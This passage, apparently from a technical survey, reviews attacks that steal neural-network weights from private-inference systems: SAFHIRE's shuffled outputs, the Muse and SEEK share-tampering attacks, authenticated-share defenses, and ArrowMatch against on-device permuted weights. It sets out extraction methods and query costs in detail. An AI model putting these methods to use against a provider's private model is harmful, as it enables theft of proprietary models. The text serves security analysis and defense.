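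Biswas and colleagues also divide SAFHIRE into two modes. With exact inference, decryption is correct and "model confidentiality rests on shuffling" alone. With noisy inference, the server adds enough randomness to satisfy the theorem's condition. Some errors then exceed the rounding limit, however, and the client computes ReLU on wrong values. They leave the effect on accuracy to future work, so their published speed and accuracy results don't describe a version of SAFHIRE with a formal privacy guarantee.

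The revision keeps some of the earlier confident claims, including the introduction's promise of "formal differential privacy guarantees" and the sentence about empirical verification, which appears just before the new discussion that qualifies it. The theorem and the analysis of the three cases, including the calculation based on 512! orders, are essentially unchanged. Most of the other visible additions explain the system, such as a summary of one round and a discussion of slow or disconnected clients.

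In the revised paper, Biswas and colleagues still write that, as far as they know, existing attacks can't exploit values in an unknown order. This was out of date by October 2026. Li and colleagues had already shown that reordered Transformer weights could run as a working model, and Kim and Lee had posted their attack on SAFHIRE itself in July. Biswas and colleagues cite neither paper.

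## What shuffled outputs still reveal: the recovery of sorted columns

Although SAFHIRE shuffles both the inputs and the outputs of its middle layers, the client can recover the values in each column of the weight matrix separately, but not their order within the column. Kim and Lee, whose attack appeared at the security conference ESORICS 2026, proved this. Biswas and colleagues had argued that the shuffling leaves the client with only a histogram of the weights.

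### Rounding, then sorting

Take a layer with two inputs, three neurons and no bias, whose weight matrix has the columns (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1). The client sends the input (1, 0), which picks out the first column. The server computes (2, −1, 3) and shuffles it, and encryption adds a small error to each value. The client might decrypt:

3.2, 1.9, −1.3

The permitted values in this example are whole numbers, so the client rounds to 3, 2 and −1, then sorts them to get −1, 2, 3. Any other shuffle would have given the same sorted list. The input (0, 1) gives 0, 1, 4 in the same way.

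Rounding works because correct decryption already requires each error to be smaller than half the gap between permitted values. Errors large enough to make an attacker round to the wrong value would also give honest clients wrong results.

Kim and Lee's theorem covers layers of any size. Let γ be the gap between permitted values, Wⱼ the jth column of the weight matrix and b the bias. If the client sends a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, it receives

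ỹ = π(Wⱼ + b) + η

where π is the secret shuffle and every error in η is smaller than γ/2. Rounding ỹ and sorting the result gives sort(Wⱼ + b) exactly. For a layer with d inputs, the client needs d such requests, plus one with an all-zero input for the sorted biases. The result doesn't depend on how the server chooses its orders or how the errors are distributed.

No method can do this in general with fewer requests. A client that has sent only (1, 0), for example, knows nothing about the second column. Kim and Lee prove that after fewer than d requests, whatever the inputs, some change to the weights would have left every response the same. A layer without biases therefore takes d requests, and a layer with biases takes d + 1.

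In a middle layer, the client has to replace the values it should have returned with zeros and a single 1. This makes the client malicious in the usual sense, although SAFHIRE's threat model allows the replacement. The attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2 didn't require it.

### Why sorted columns are not a weight matrix

In the example, the client now knows the sets {−1, 2, 3} and {0, 1, 4}, but not which values share a row. The −1 could go with any of the three values in the other set, the 2 with either of the remaining two, and the 3 with the last. This gives six possible pairings, each describing a different layer. The neuron with a first weight of 2 computes 2x₁ in the real layer, but would compute 2x₁ + 4x₂ in another pairing.

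The client still learns much more from the sorted columns than from a histogram. The six values in the matrix are all different, so a histogram leaves 720 possible matrices. The sorted columns leave 36, or 72 if the client doesn't know which column comes first. Many of these matrices differ only in the order of the neurons or the inputs, so there are only six ways to pair the values in one column with those in the other.

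The first layer of ResNet-20 has 16 neurons and 27 columns in Kim and Lee's experiments. If the values in each column were all different, there would be (16!)²⁶ possible pairings, or about 10³⁴⁶. The attack on shuffled Transformers showed that a large number of possibilities doesn't necessarily make the right one hard to find. But Kim and Lee don't claim to find the right pairing, and they state that they recover sorted columns "rather than the full weight matrix".

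Sorted columns alone don't give the client a network it can run, so the result falls short of all four grades of extraction that Jagielski and colleagues defined. For SAFHIRE's first layer, Biswas and colleagues had already conceded that a client can recover every column in the same unknown order, which reveals more than sorted columns do. The result is new for the middle layers, where the two papers disagree about whether a client can separate one column from another.

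Biases add another ambiguity. Suppose the three neurons above had biases of 4, 1 and 0. The input (1, 0) would then give 6, 0 and 3, which the client sorts into 0, 3, 6. It also knows the sorted biases, 0, 1, 4. Subtracting these gives 0, 2, 2 instead of the true weights, −1, 2, 3, because sorting has separated each bias from its neuron. Kim and Lee confirmed this on a small digit-reading network with biases. They recovered the sorted sums of weights and biases exactly in both layers, but adding the separately sorted weights and biases never gave the right list.

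The same applies to Kim and Lee's main test network, ResNet-20. Its convolutions have no biases during training, but each is followed by batch normalization, which rescales and shifts every channel. Kim and Lee merge this step into the convolution, as is common when deploying a network, and the shift becomes a bias. They call the merged layers bias-free in the main text, but correctly state in the appendix that the client sees the merged weights and biases together.

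### What fresh shuffles change

Drawing a new output order for every request makes no difference, because the client sorts the outputs anyway. Drawing a new input order each time does slow the attack. If the input order stays fixed, the client can send a 1 in each position in turn and get every column exactly once. If it changes, each request returns a random column, so the client will see some columns repeatedly before it has seen them all.

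This is the coupon collector's problem, familiar to anyone who has tried to complete a sticker album by buying random packets. Kim and Lee show that

d(ln d + c)

requests recover every distinct sorted column with a probability of at least 1 − e⁻ᶜ. For the widest layers of ResNet-20, which have 576 inputs, a 95% chance takes about 5,400 requests instead of 577. In simulations, the client needed only 58% to 87% of the number given by the formula.

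Kim and Lee's main figure, 5,712 requests for all 21 convolutional layers, assumes that the input orders stay fixed while the client works through a layer. They say this holds because SAFHIRE keeps its orders for a whole session, but each session is a single inference, in which the client visits each layer only once. The larger number therefore applies to SAFHIRE.

The units also differ, because the 5,712 requests are to single layers and each inference includes one request to every layer. By Kim and Lee's count of inputs, about 5,400 whole inferences would therefore give enough requests for any layer. Biswas and colleagues report that an 8-bit ResNet-20 inference takes 114 seconds with one processor thread and a slow connection, so 5,400 in a row would take about a week. With 32 threads, the computation alone would take about 30 hours.

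Kim and Lee contrast their 5,712 requests with the hundreds of thousands or millions of queries in the 2020 attack on small ReLU networks. The comparison is uneven because the earlier attack used only the networks' final outputs and recovered working weights.

Another difficulty is that Kim and Lee treat ResNet-20's first convolutional layer as having 27 inputs, which are the 3 × 3 pixels under a filter in each of three color channels. SAFHIRE's client instead sends a whole image of 3,072 numbers, and the server shuffles the outputs from all positions together. If the client sends an image of zeros with a single 1 away from the edge, the outputs include nine weights from each filter. With 16 filters, the client would see 144 weights mixed together, whereas in the experiments it sees 16 at a time.

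The theorem still applies if the convolution is written as one large matrix, but its columns are longer and reveal less about where each weight belongs. There are also more inputs, although Biswas and colleagues note that most of the requests would be redundant. The experiments on convolutions therefore show what a client learns from one image patch at a time, which is more than SAFHIRE's interface gives it in a single request.

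### Two arguments against the privacy guarantee

Kim and Lee give two separate reasons why SAFHIRE's differential-privacy argument doesn't protect the weights.

One problem is that, as they read it, differential privacy limits how much the output can change when the input changes and the model stays fixed, while model confidentiality depends on how much the output changes when the model changes and the input stays fixed. For example, a server that ignores its input and always returns its complete weight matrix satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, because its output reveals nothing about the input, but it gives away the whole model.

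Kim and Lee formalize this with a security game. The client picks two models whose sorted columns differ, and the server runs one without revealing which. After d requests, the client can sort the outputs and identify the model every time, whatever privacy guarantee the server offers for inputs.

Biswas and colleagues describe their theorem as protecting the server's model, so one could argue that the guarantee was meant to compare models. But they never define which models count as neighbors.

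The other argument doesn't depend on that definition. SAFHIRE's errors are too small to hide a difference of one step between outputs. If a neuron outputs 3 for one input and 4 for another, measured in steps, the client sees a number between 2.5 and 3.5 with probability 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. The condition for differential privacy then becomes

1 ≤ e^ε₀ · 0 + δ₀

δ₀, the allowance for failures, must therefore be at least 1, which leaves no guarantee. The same calculation works if the 3 and the 4 come from two different models given the same input.

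Gaps of this size are unavoidable. When the client changes one entry of an all-zero input to 1, each neuron's output changes by one of its weights. Every nonzero weight is at least one step in size, so a layer with even one nonzero weight fails the condition. Restricting the guarantee to inputs whose outputs are less than a step apart wouldn't help, because permitted values that close together are equal, and the guarantee would cover only outputs that were already the same.

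Kim and Lee's proof assumes that the errors never exceed the limit, whereas a true bell curve has no strict limit. But rare exceptions barely help the defender. If decryption fails with probability q, the same inequality gives

δ₀ ≥ 1 − q − q · e^ε₀

If decryption fails once in a million times and e^ε₀ is 3, δ₀ is at least 0.999996, so noise that provides meaningful privacy has to make decryption fail often.

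### Encrypted runs and simulations

Kim and Lee tested the recovery under real encryption only on ResNet-20. For larger networks, they simulated the errors and shuffles one layer at a time. These networks were eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and ViT-B/16, a vision Transformer.

| Network | Encrypted or simulated | Layers tested | Precision | Largest error in the sorted columns |
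|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 0.27 million parameters | Encrypted | 21 convolutional | 8 bits | 0 |
| Eight ImageNet classifiers, up to 58 million parameters | Simulated | 600 convolutional | 4, 8 and 12 bits | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, 86 million parameters | Simulated | 37 linear | 8 bits | 0 |

The encrypted attack was run twice, once with fixed orders and once with a new order for every request, and each run took 5,712 requests. That is only one request per column plus one for the biases, so the second run must have redrawn only the output orders. Fresh input orders, which SAFHIRE also uses, were tested in simulation.

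The encrypted runs are more informative than the simulations because they show that real encryption errors stayed small enough for rounding to remove them. The simulated errors were within the limit by design, so the theorem already implied a perfect result. The simulations mainly check that the method works on large layers, the widest of which had 4,608 inputs and 2,048 neurons.

The encryption software was Concrete, made by Zama. Kim and Lee describe it as the software SAFHIRE uses, but Biswas and colleagues implemented SAFHIRE in the programming language Julia, so nobody has published a run of this attack against the original SAFHIRE code. The difference matters little for the rounding step, since any implementation has to decrypt correctly, but it matters more for convolutions, where SAFHIRE shuffles whole images.

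Based on the ViT-B/16 result, Kim and Lee write that the recovery also applies to the language model that PermLLM runs, but they later exclude PermLLM itself from the theorem. The simulation shows that the sorted columns of a Transformer's linear layers can be recovered if a client can query those layers directly in this way. It doesn't show that PermLLM gives its user that access.

### Identifying a model

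Sorted columns are enough to tell one network from another. Kim and Lee reduce each column to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For the columns in the example, the norms are √14 and √17, or about 3.74 and 4.12. A column's norm doesn't depend on the order of its values. Sorting the norms also removes the order of the columns, and the short sorted list serves as the model's fingerprint.

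Twenty copies of ResNet-20 were trained on the same small photographs, each from a different random start, and fingerprints were taken from the first layer. Repeated fingerprints of the same model always matched exactly, while those of the two closest models were 0.298 apart, so all 20 could be identified. With a harder set of images and longer training, the smallest distance between models rose to 0.565.

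To identify a model, the client needs a reference fingerprint, either from the model's weights or from an earlier reading. The client could then check whether a provider was running a particular public network, or whether two services used the same one. It couldn't identify a private model it had never encountered. Also, 20 models is a small number compared with how many are in public use.

Column norms can also link a fine-tuned model to the network it came from. Kim and Lee made three descendants of each of five networks, with mild, moderate and aggressive fine-tuning. Using the column norms from three layers, they matched each descendant to the closest of their 20 original networks and found the right parent in all 15 cases.

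The margin shrank quickly as fine-tuning became heavier. The ratio of the smallest distance between any two parents to the largest distance between a parent and its descendant was 26.7 for mild fine-tuning, 6.0 for moderate and 1.59 for aggressive. Even heavier fine-tuning might make the match unreliable.

On ResNet-50, which has about 25.5 million parameters, the distance between two separately trained versions was 1,106.43. The distance between one of them and its fine-tuned descendant was 1.38, about 800 times smaller. But the fine-tuning consisted of only two passes over 500 images, so the ratio is weak evidence about a model that a company has adapted extensively.

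Research on language models also suggests that statistics that ignore weight order can reveal a model's origin. *modelDNA* (2026) builds on earlier work that measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compared models by the pattern across layers. Unrelated models had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, while models derived from one another scored above 0.9. The spread of a matrix's values doesn't depend on their order, so sorted columns would be enough to calculate it if the layers had no biases.

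*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested such comparisons on fine-tuned models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families after shuffling their hidden neurons. A direct comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal, while the paper's own score changed by less than one part in ten million. However, calculating that score requires knowing which values share a row, because it uses products of weight matrices. Both methods also start from a model's complete weight files, so they don't show that a client of a private-inference system could trace a language model.

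Having its model identified is less serious for a provider than having the weights copied, but it could still do harm by revealing that an expensive service runs on a lightly modified public model, or by showing a competitor which model to start from.

### Whether column norms help to copy a model

Kim and Lee also claim that the leak makes it easier to copy a model by distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output scores of an existing one (the teacher). SAFHIRE gives the client these scores. Kim and Lee trained some students on the scores alone and others with an added penalty that pulled their column norms towards the teacher's. The penalty raised accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points.

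A control experiment weakens this claim. Kim and Lee gave students the column norms of a network trained independently of the teacher, and most of the gain remained. With 5,000 training images, students with the teacher's norms reached an average accuracy of 74.7%, and those with the other network's norms reached 74.0%. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their appendix that the gain is "largely structural", but neither the abstract nor the main text mentions this.

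So the students mostly benefited from knowing what column norms look like in any trained ResNet-20, which an attacker could learn by training one. At smaller budgets, students did best when they also received the distribution of weight values in each layer, but the control result was published only for the largest budget. Even the best students stayed well below the teacher's 82.9%.

### How much noise it takes to hide the columns

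A server could deliberately add errors larger than the decryption limit, so that exact recovery is no longer guaranteed. If the client sees 3.6, for example, the true value might be 3 with an error of 0.6 or 4 with an error of −0.4. But an inexact fingerprint still identifies the right model if it is closer to that model than to any other.

Kim and Lee added Gaussian noise, truncated at some multiple of the decryption limit, to every convolutional layer. They checked how many of the 20 ResNet-20 models they could still identify and how well the networks worked. They also measured accuracy on ResNet-56, a deeper network of the same kind.

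| Maximum noise, relative to the decryption limit | ResNet-20 models identified | ResNet-20 accuracy | ResNet-20 predictions unchanged | ResNet-56 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20 of 20 | 82.2% | 100% | 82.2% |
| 100× | 20 of 20 | 82.2% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| 1,000× | 1 of 20 | 59.0% | 63.7% | 48.9% |
| 5,000× | 1 of 20 | 10.1% | 10.6% | 10.0% |

At 100 times the limit, the noise reaches about 0.2 in the network's own units and has little effect on the networks' accuracy or the fingerprint. At 1,000 times, the client does no better than guessing among the 20 models, but the network misclassifies about two in five images. At 5,000 times, the network's accuracy also falls to chance, which is about one in ten because there are ten kinds of image.

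The ResNet-20 results leave a wide gap between 100 and 1,000 times the limit. Kim and Lee tested nine noise levels on ResNet-56 and found none that prevented the recovery but left the network usable. Larger networks may tolerate even less noise. On ResNet-50, accuracy collapsed between 30 and 70 times the limit because the errors built up over 53 layers.

They also derived a noise level below which identification is certain to succeed. For the first layer of ResNet-20, it is about 2.7 times the decryption limit, far below the level at which identification failed in practice. The derivation assumes that the errors in all the values combine in the most damaging way, but random errors partly cancel out when the client calculates a norm. A server whose noise exceeds the derived level may therefore still be exposed.

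Changing the distribution of the noise doesn't make the defense work. At 1,000 times the limit, bell-curve noise harmed accuracy the least of the kinds tested. Uniform noise reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 18.7%, and noise that always took its largest positive or negative value reduced it to 10.0%.

A client can also average the results of repeated requests. With noise at 1,000 times the limit, five repetitions reduced the average error in the recovered columns from 0.92 to 0.38. As with BAYHENN, more noise increases the number of requests needed but doesn't rule out recovery. However, repeating a request for the same column requires a fixed input order, which SAFHIRE doesn't have, and heavy noise would make it harder for the client to recognize a column it had already seen. The experiment doesn't show how well averaging works under those conditions.

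These results apply to networks trained in the ordinary way, with independent noise added afterwards. BAYHENN uses a network trained to work with uncertain weights. Similar training might let an image classifier tolerate more noise, but Kim and Lee didn't test this.

### SAFHIRE's revised paper

Biswas and colleagues have not replied to the attack directly, and they still write in their revised paper that individual columns in the middle layers "cannot be isolated even up to permutation". The theorem contradicts this, because a request with a single 1 returns the values of a single column, even though the client doesn't know which column it is.

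The revision's noisy mode is consistent with the second argument, since it needs errors beyond the decryption limit. Biswas and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of the outputs before adding noise, to reduce the amount needed. Kim and Lee's experiments give a first indication of how much the noisy mode would reduce accuracy. However, they added noise without narrowing the range, and they measured whether it prevented identification rather than whether it met a formal privacy guarantee.

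## When the client sees nothing but can alter hidden values: Muse and SEEK

SAFHIRE and PermLLM let the client see layer outputs, while hybrid systems keep those outputs secret-shared throughout. A hybrid system's client can still recover the weights if it violates the protocol, because it can alter its share of every hidden value.

### How hybrid protocols run

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) describes several of these systems. Delphi uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the nonlinear steps, and passes values between them as secret shares. CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah replace the garbled circuits with faster protocols for comparing hidden numbers. ReLU uses this comparison to tell positive numbers from negative ones.

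At the end, the server sends its share of the prediction to the client, which adds its own share to recover the prediction. A semi-honest client learns nothing beyond that prediction.

But the parties exchange messages at every layer, and Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out in their slides on Muse that each exchange gives the client a chance to cheat. By changing its share, the client can shift the hidden value by any amount without the server noticing, although the client still doesn't know what the value was.

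Lehmkuhl and colleagues argue that designers should expect this from clients. A service has one server, usually run by an organization with a reputation to protect, but it may have thousands of clients with different motives, many of them anonymous.

### Muse's attack: making the network linear

Without its nonlinear steps, a neural network would be a linear function, and a client could solve for it. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' attack removes the effect of ReLU. The client adds a large number to its share of the hidden value. This makes the value positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The client then subtracts the same number from its share of the result.

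In the two-neuron network from the introduction, the input (1, 2) gives A = 1 and B = −1. ReLU turns B into 0, and the answer is 3·1 + 5·0 + 2 = 5. If the client adds 100 to B before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards, B is still −1 and the answer becomes 3·1 + 5·(−1) + 2 = 0. If it does this for both neurons, the network computes

3(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5(x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 2 = 11x₁ + 2x₂ − 15

The numbers 11, 2 and −15 combine weights from both layers. The client can separate one layer's weights from the other's because it can also shift a hidden value without undoing the shift. For example, adding 1 to B after the ReLU raises the answer by 5, which is B's outgoing weight.

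Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that the attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a network's inputs and outputs, which is the 2020 attack on small ReLU networks. Their slides give the lower figure as 24. According to the slides, the new attack recovers the weights perfectly, and the number of queries it needs depends on the number of parameters rather than the depth.

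The slides also describe tests on networks with 60 times as many parameters and 100 times the depth. The depth figure is hard to reconcile with Chen and Fan, who list the deepest network as having ten layers for Muse and four for the 2020 attack.

According to Chen and Fan, Muse's attack takes 1/n_c queries per parameter. They don't define n_c, but it is probably the number of classes, since each query returns one score per class and each score gives one equation. Attacking a network with 100,000 parameters and ten classes would then take about 10,000 queries.

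### SEEK: reading hidden values from labels

Muse's attack needs the final scores. A server could return only the predicted label, such as "cat", which reveals much less, but Chen and Fan's attack, SEEK, works even then.

The client first finds a point where the network is undecided between two labels, so that almost any further change to the hidden values would tip the answer. It then makes a change that has no effect unless a chosen hidden value crosses zero. Suppose that value is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Adding 2 gives −1, which still becomes 0, so the network remains undecided. Adding 4 gives 1, and the answer tips. The client finds that the answer starts to tip when it adds more than 3, so the value must be −3. A similar method works for positive values.

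Chen and Fan compare this to safe-error attacks on security chips, in which an attacker disturbs one step of a calculation and checks whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the attacker learns that the disturbed value didn't matter.

Once the client can read hidden values, it can recover the weights much as it can in GELU-Net. It can also use its shifts to choose a layer's inputs. The client can therefore get the same layer outputs from SEEK that GELU-Net reveals directly, but it has to work them out from many queries.

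Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. They needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and each query required a whole inference. Their abstract gives the average error as less than 0.03%, but their experiments averaged about 0.004% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. They don't report how accurate a complete copy of the model would be.

An average of 45.8 queries is reasonable for this method. Determining a number to within 0.004% takes about 15 yes-or-no answers, because each answer at best halves the remaining range. Each answer requires two queries, one for each label, to check whether the network is still undecided, so the total is about 30 queries.

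The client reads each value separately, so errors don't build up from layer to layer, and many clients could divide the work. At 45.8 queries per parameter, ResNet-18 would take about 536 million queries, close to Kim and Lee's total of 5 × 10⁸. If each inference took one second, a single client would need 17 years, but a thousand working at once would need about six days.

Chen and Fan tested the method only with ReLU, but they write that it would also work with other functions made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU, and with functions that are linear over part of their range.

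They also considered whether the server could shuffle the values before each joint protocol, so that the client wouldn't know which neuron it was altering. In their view, shuffling "only increases the difficulty of this attack by a constant factor", but they give no experiment or proof.

### Why these attacks can recover the original weights

An attacker who uses only inputs and outputs cannot achieve exact extraction, the strictest of Jagielski and colleagues' four goals, because reordering or rescaling the neurons can leave every output unchanged.

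Chen and Fan classify both Muse's attack and SEEK as exact. The client receives its shares in a fixed order, so it knows which neuron it is altering. It also knows the size of each shift in the network's own units, which determines the scale.

The last layer is an exception for SEEK. A label depends only on which class has the highest score, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the label. Chen and Fan therefore recover this layer's weights only up to such constants. The copy still gives the same labels, so it is functionally equivalent for a service that reveals only labels.

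### How much visible outputs save an attacker

ResNet-18's widest layers have 4,608 inputs, so a client that sees the layer outputs in order would need at most about 4,600 inferences. SEEK takes more than 100,000 times as many inferences.

| What the client receives | Can it alter hidden values? | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores (2020 attack) | No | About 30 to 200, depending on the network |
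| Final label (SEEK) | Yes | About 46 |
| Final scores (Muse's attack) | Yes | Probably 1 divided by the number of classes |
| Every layer output, in order | Not needed | At most about 0.0004 for ResNet-18 |

Most of the difference in query counts between SEEK and the attack on visible outputs seems to come from how little a label reveals. ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes, so a server that returned all its scores would give a client 1,000 numbers per query. If Muse's attack stayed as efficient at this size, it would need about 11,700 queries, less than three times the number for visible outputs. This is only a calculation, and rounding errors might make the attack fail on so deep a network. Still, it suggests that hiding the layer outputs gives little protection if the server returns detailed scores and can't detect tampering.

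Kim and Lee compare SEEK's total requests with their own 5,712 single-layer requests, but SEEK's network had about 43 times as many parameters, and Kim and Lee recovered only sorted columns.

The more important difference is whether the client has to break the protocol. In GELU-Net, the client sees the layer outputs and can solve for the weights while following the protocol, so checking its behavior wouldn't help. Muse's attack and SEEK require the client to alter its shares of the hidden values, which the server can be set up to detect.

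### How authenticated shares expose tampering

The server can detect these changes by attaching a secret tag to every hidden value. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, called authenticated sharing. The server picks a secret random number α, and for every hidden value x, the two parties hold shares of both x and its tag αx.

Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 101, the hidden value is 5 and α is 37. The tag is 37 × 5 = 185, which wraps around to 84. If the client adds 3 to its share of the value, the correct tag for 8 is 94, so it must also add 10 to its share of the tag. But it can't calculate the 10 without knowing α. In general, a client that changes the value by β and the tag by β′ escapes detection only if

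β′ = αβ

For any nonzero β, only one value of α satisfies this equation, so the client has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly. Real systems use much larger numbers. With a 44-bit prime, the chance is at most about one in nine trillion.

Tags are easy to maintain through a linear layer, because multiplying the tags by the weights gives the tags of the result: W(αx) = α(Wx). ReLU is harder because the parties need a new tag for its output, and neither may learn the value or whether it was positive.

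Muse, which Lehmkuhl and colleagues designed to stop their own attack, adds tags to Delphi. To run a garbled circuit, the client needs secret labels that represent its inputs. Muse uses a method called conditional disclosure of secrets to give the client the right labels only if its values pass a check against the tags. The garbled circuit then prevents the client from changing the calculation itself.

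Chandran and colleagues introduced SIMC in 2022, which provides this protection with less than a twentieth of Muse's communication. SIMC uses the random labels that the garbled circuit outputs to encrypt the shares of ReLU's output and its tag. Xu and colleagues reduced the overhead further in SIMC 2.0 by leaving only the test for positive numbers inside the garbled circuit.

*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) shows how a single check at the end can cover a whole inference. The parties multiply all the tag differences by random numbers and add them up. Each correct tag gives a difference of zero, so if the total isn't zero, the server stops and keeps its share of the prediction. The client then gets neither the scores that Muse's attack needs nor the label that SEEK needs.

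All these protocols assume a semi-honest server, whereas Dong and colleagues' Fusion guards against a malicious one. The client mixes its data with public examples whose answers it already knows, so that it can catch a server using a bad model. But Fusion assumes that the client follows the protocol, so it doesn't protect the weights from Muse's attack or SEEK. A system advertised as having "malicious security" may therefore protect against a malicious server but not a malicious client.

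### Client-malicious protocols in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still rely on tags but produce them differently. CRISP, which Fang and colleagues presented in February 2026, replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function such as ReLU into two keys. Neither key reveals anything on its own, and each party uses its key to calculate its share of the result. CRISP also stores each value and its tag as the two parts of a complex number, so the server can process both at once. Fang and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with seven, both far smaller than a modern language model.

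*CRISP* also warns that combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits, which keep the same labels for several inputs, might let the client learn the values going into and out of each ReLU. The client could then solve for the weights as in GELU-Net. Fang and colleagues tried this calculation on one layer of the seven-layer network and got a mean squared error below 0.0001. This does not break SIMC itself, since its security proof covers only the basic protocol.

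The check's security also depends on the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Computers work fastest with powers of two, but *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) notes that switching from a prime to a power of two lets a client tamper successfully half the time. If arithmetic wraps around at 256 and the client adds 128 to a value, the tag must change by 128α, which wraps around to 0 whenever α is even. The client can therefore leave the tag alone and pass the check half the time. Adding 128 also flips the value's sign, which changes whether ReLU keeps the value or replaces it with 0.

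Fang and colleagues use powers of two and cite a standard remedy: calculating with extra digits and making the tags longer than the values. However, they ran their experiments on 32-bit values with 32-bit arithmetic, which appears to leave no room for the extra digits. Their timings may therefore understate how long the secure version takes.

The 2025 system instead adds a helper, a third party that follows the protocol and doesn't collude with anyone. This makes protection against cheating more efficient, but the owner of the weights has to find a helper it can trust.

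Authenticated shares force a client to follow the protocol, but they don't limit which inputs it can choose. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when a hidden number becomes too large for the arithmetic and wraps around, the network's output jumps, even if its nonlinear steps are smooth. They used these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth nonlinear steps, at much lower numerical precision than earlier attacks needed. If chosen inputs are enough to cause the jumps, as in the earlier attacks that this work extends, authenticating the shares would not prevent the attack.

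## Permuted weights on the client's own device: ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio

Authenticated shares work because the server takes part in every step and can stop when a check fails. A provider that puts its whole model on the client's device can't do this. It relies instead on the protected area of the device's processor (the trusted execution environment) and disguises the weights before they reach the graphics chip, which the client can read. Researchers broke five of these disguises in 2025, and other researchers broke the proposed replacement in 2026.

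### What the graphics chip receives

Reordering neurons without also moving their outgoing weights changes a network's answers, and on-device schemes rely on this. In TransLinkGuard, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, adjacent layers use different secret orders, and the protected area rearranges each layer's output to match the next layer's order. A client that copies the weights from the graphics chip can't run them without knowing these orders.

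The client doesn't see the true layer outputs either, because the protected area adds random numbers to a layer's input before releasing it, then removes their effect from the product. This leaves the client with the disguised weights to attack, so such attacks are only indirect evidence about shuffled layer outputs. A shuffled layer output has one number per neuron, which is hard to recognize by itself, whereas a reordered weight matrix keeps all of a neuron's incoming weights together, usually at least 768 numbers in BERT-Base, a small language model.

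### Matching neurons to a public model

*Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) tested TransLinkGuard and four other schemes: SOTER, ShadowNet, Tempo and TSQP. These schemes mostly reorder the neurons' weight lists, multiply them by secret numbers, or both. The protected area can undo these changes with little computation.

A list of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Reordering the lists moves the arrow to another place in the matrix, and multiplying it by a positive number changes its length, but neither changes its direction. Most providers fine-tune a public model, which barely changes the directions, so the client can download that model and look for arrows that point in nearly the same direction as those on the device.

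Suppose two neurons in the public model have the weights (3, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 3.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 1, 1.9). The provider halves the first list, doubles the second and swaps them. The client sees:

- (0.2, 2, 3.8)
- (1.55, 1.95, 0.05)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows match in direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The first list has a similarity of 0.999 to the public neuron (0, 1, 2) and 0.40 to (3, 4, 0), so the client can tell which neuron it came from.

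The signal is even clearer in real networks. Wang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned neuron had an average similarity of 0.9994 to its public original and only 0.20 to the next closest public neuron.

Their attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each disguised list with the closest public one and takes an initial length from the public model. The client then trains the copy on less than 1% of the original training set, labeled by the deployed model. Wang and colleagues recovered at least 99.98% of the secret order in the networks for which they report the matching separately.

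The table gives the accuracy of the resulting copies on three of the twelve tests. ViT-Base is an image classifier, CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and SST-2 is the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| What the client starts from | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | BERT-Base, SST-2 | GPT2-XL, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unprotected weights | 92.8% | 91.9% | 95.0% |
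| TransLinkGuard's weights, after matching | 89.9% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| TransLinkGuard's weights, used as they are | 5.4% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| The public model alone | 44.1% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

The designers of earlier schemes had tested them by training a copy directly from the disguised weights. That attack is weaker than one that starts from the public model, so the tests made the disguises look much stronger than they were.

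TSQP is meant to prevent this kind of comparison by training the private model to differ from the public model it was built from. But the provider can't make the two very different without losing accuracy, because the private model depends on what the public one has learned. Across all twelve tests, ArrowMatch's copies of models protected by TSQP were on average 1.64 times as accurate as copies trained from the public model alone. With no protection, ArrowMatch's copies were 1.70 times as accurate.

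### ArrowCloak's shared mask

Wang and colleagues proposed a new scheme, ArrowCloak, to hide the directions as well. It combines many of a layer's weight lists into one secret list v. If w is a neuron's true list, ArrowCloak releases

p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from neuron to neuron. It then puts the results in a secret order. The mask q·v turns each arrow away from its original direction.

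The protected area can remove the mask with little computation because every neuron uses the same v. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 neurons, it multiplies each token's input by v once, which takes 768 multiplications, and reuses the result for every neuron. Running the whole layer in the protected area would take about 590,000 multiplications per token. On a real device, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds inside the protected area alone.

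ArrowMatch did much worse against ArrowCloak, producing copies that were on average only 1.10 times as accurate as those made from the public model alone. But with BERT-Base on SST-2, its copy still reached 73.5% accuracy, 18 percentage points above that baseline. More importantly, Wang and colleagues had designed ArrowCloak to stop ArrowMatch, so this test couldn't show how well ArrowCloak would resist an attack aimed at its mask.

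### How ArrowRevelio removes the mask

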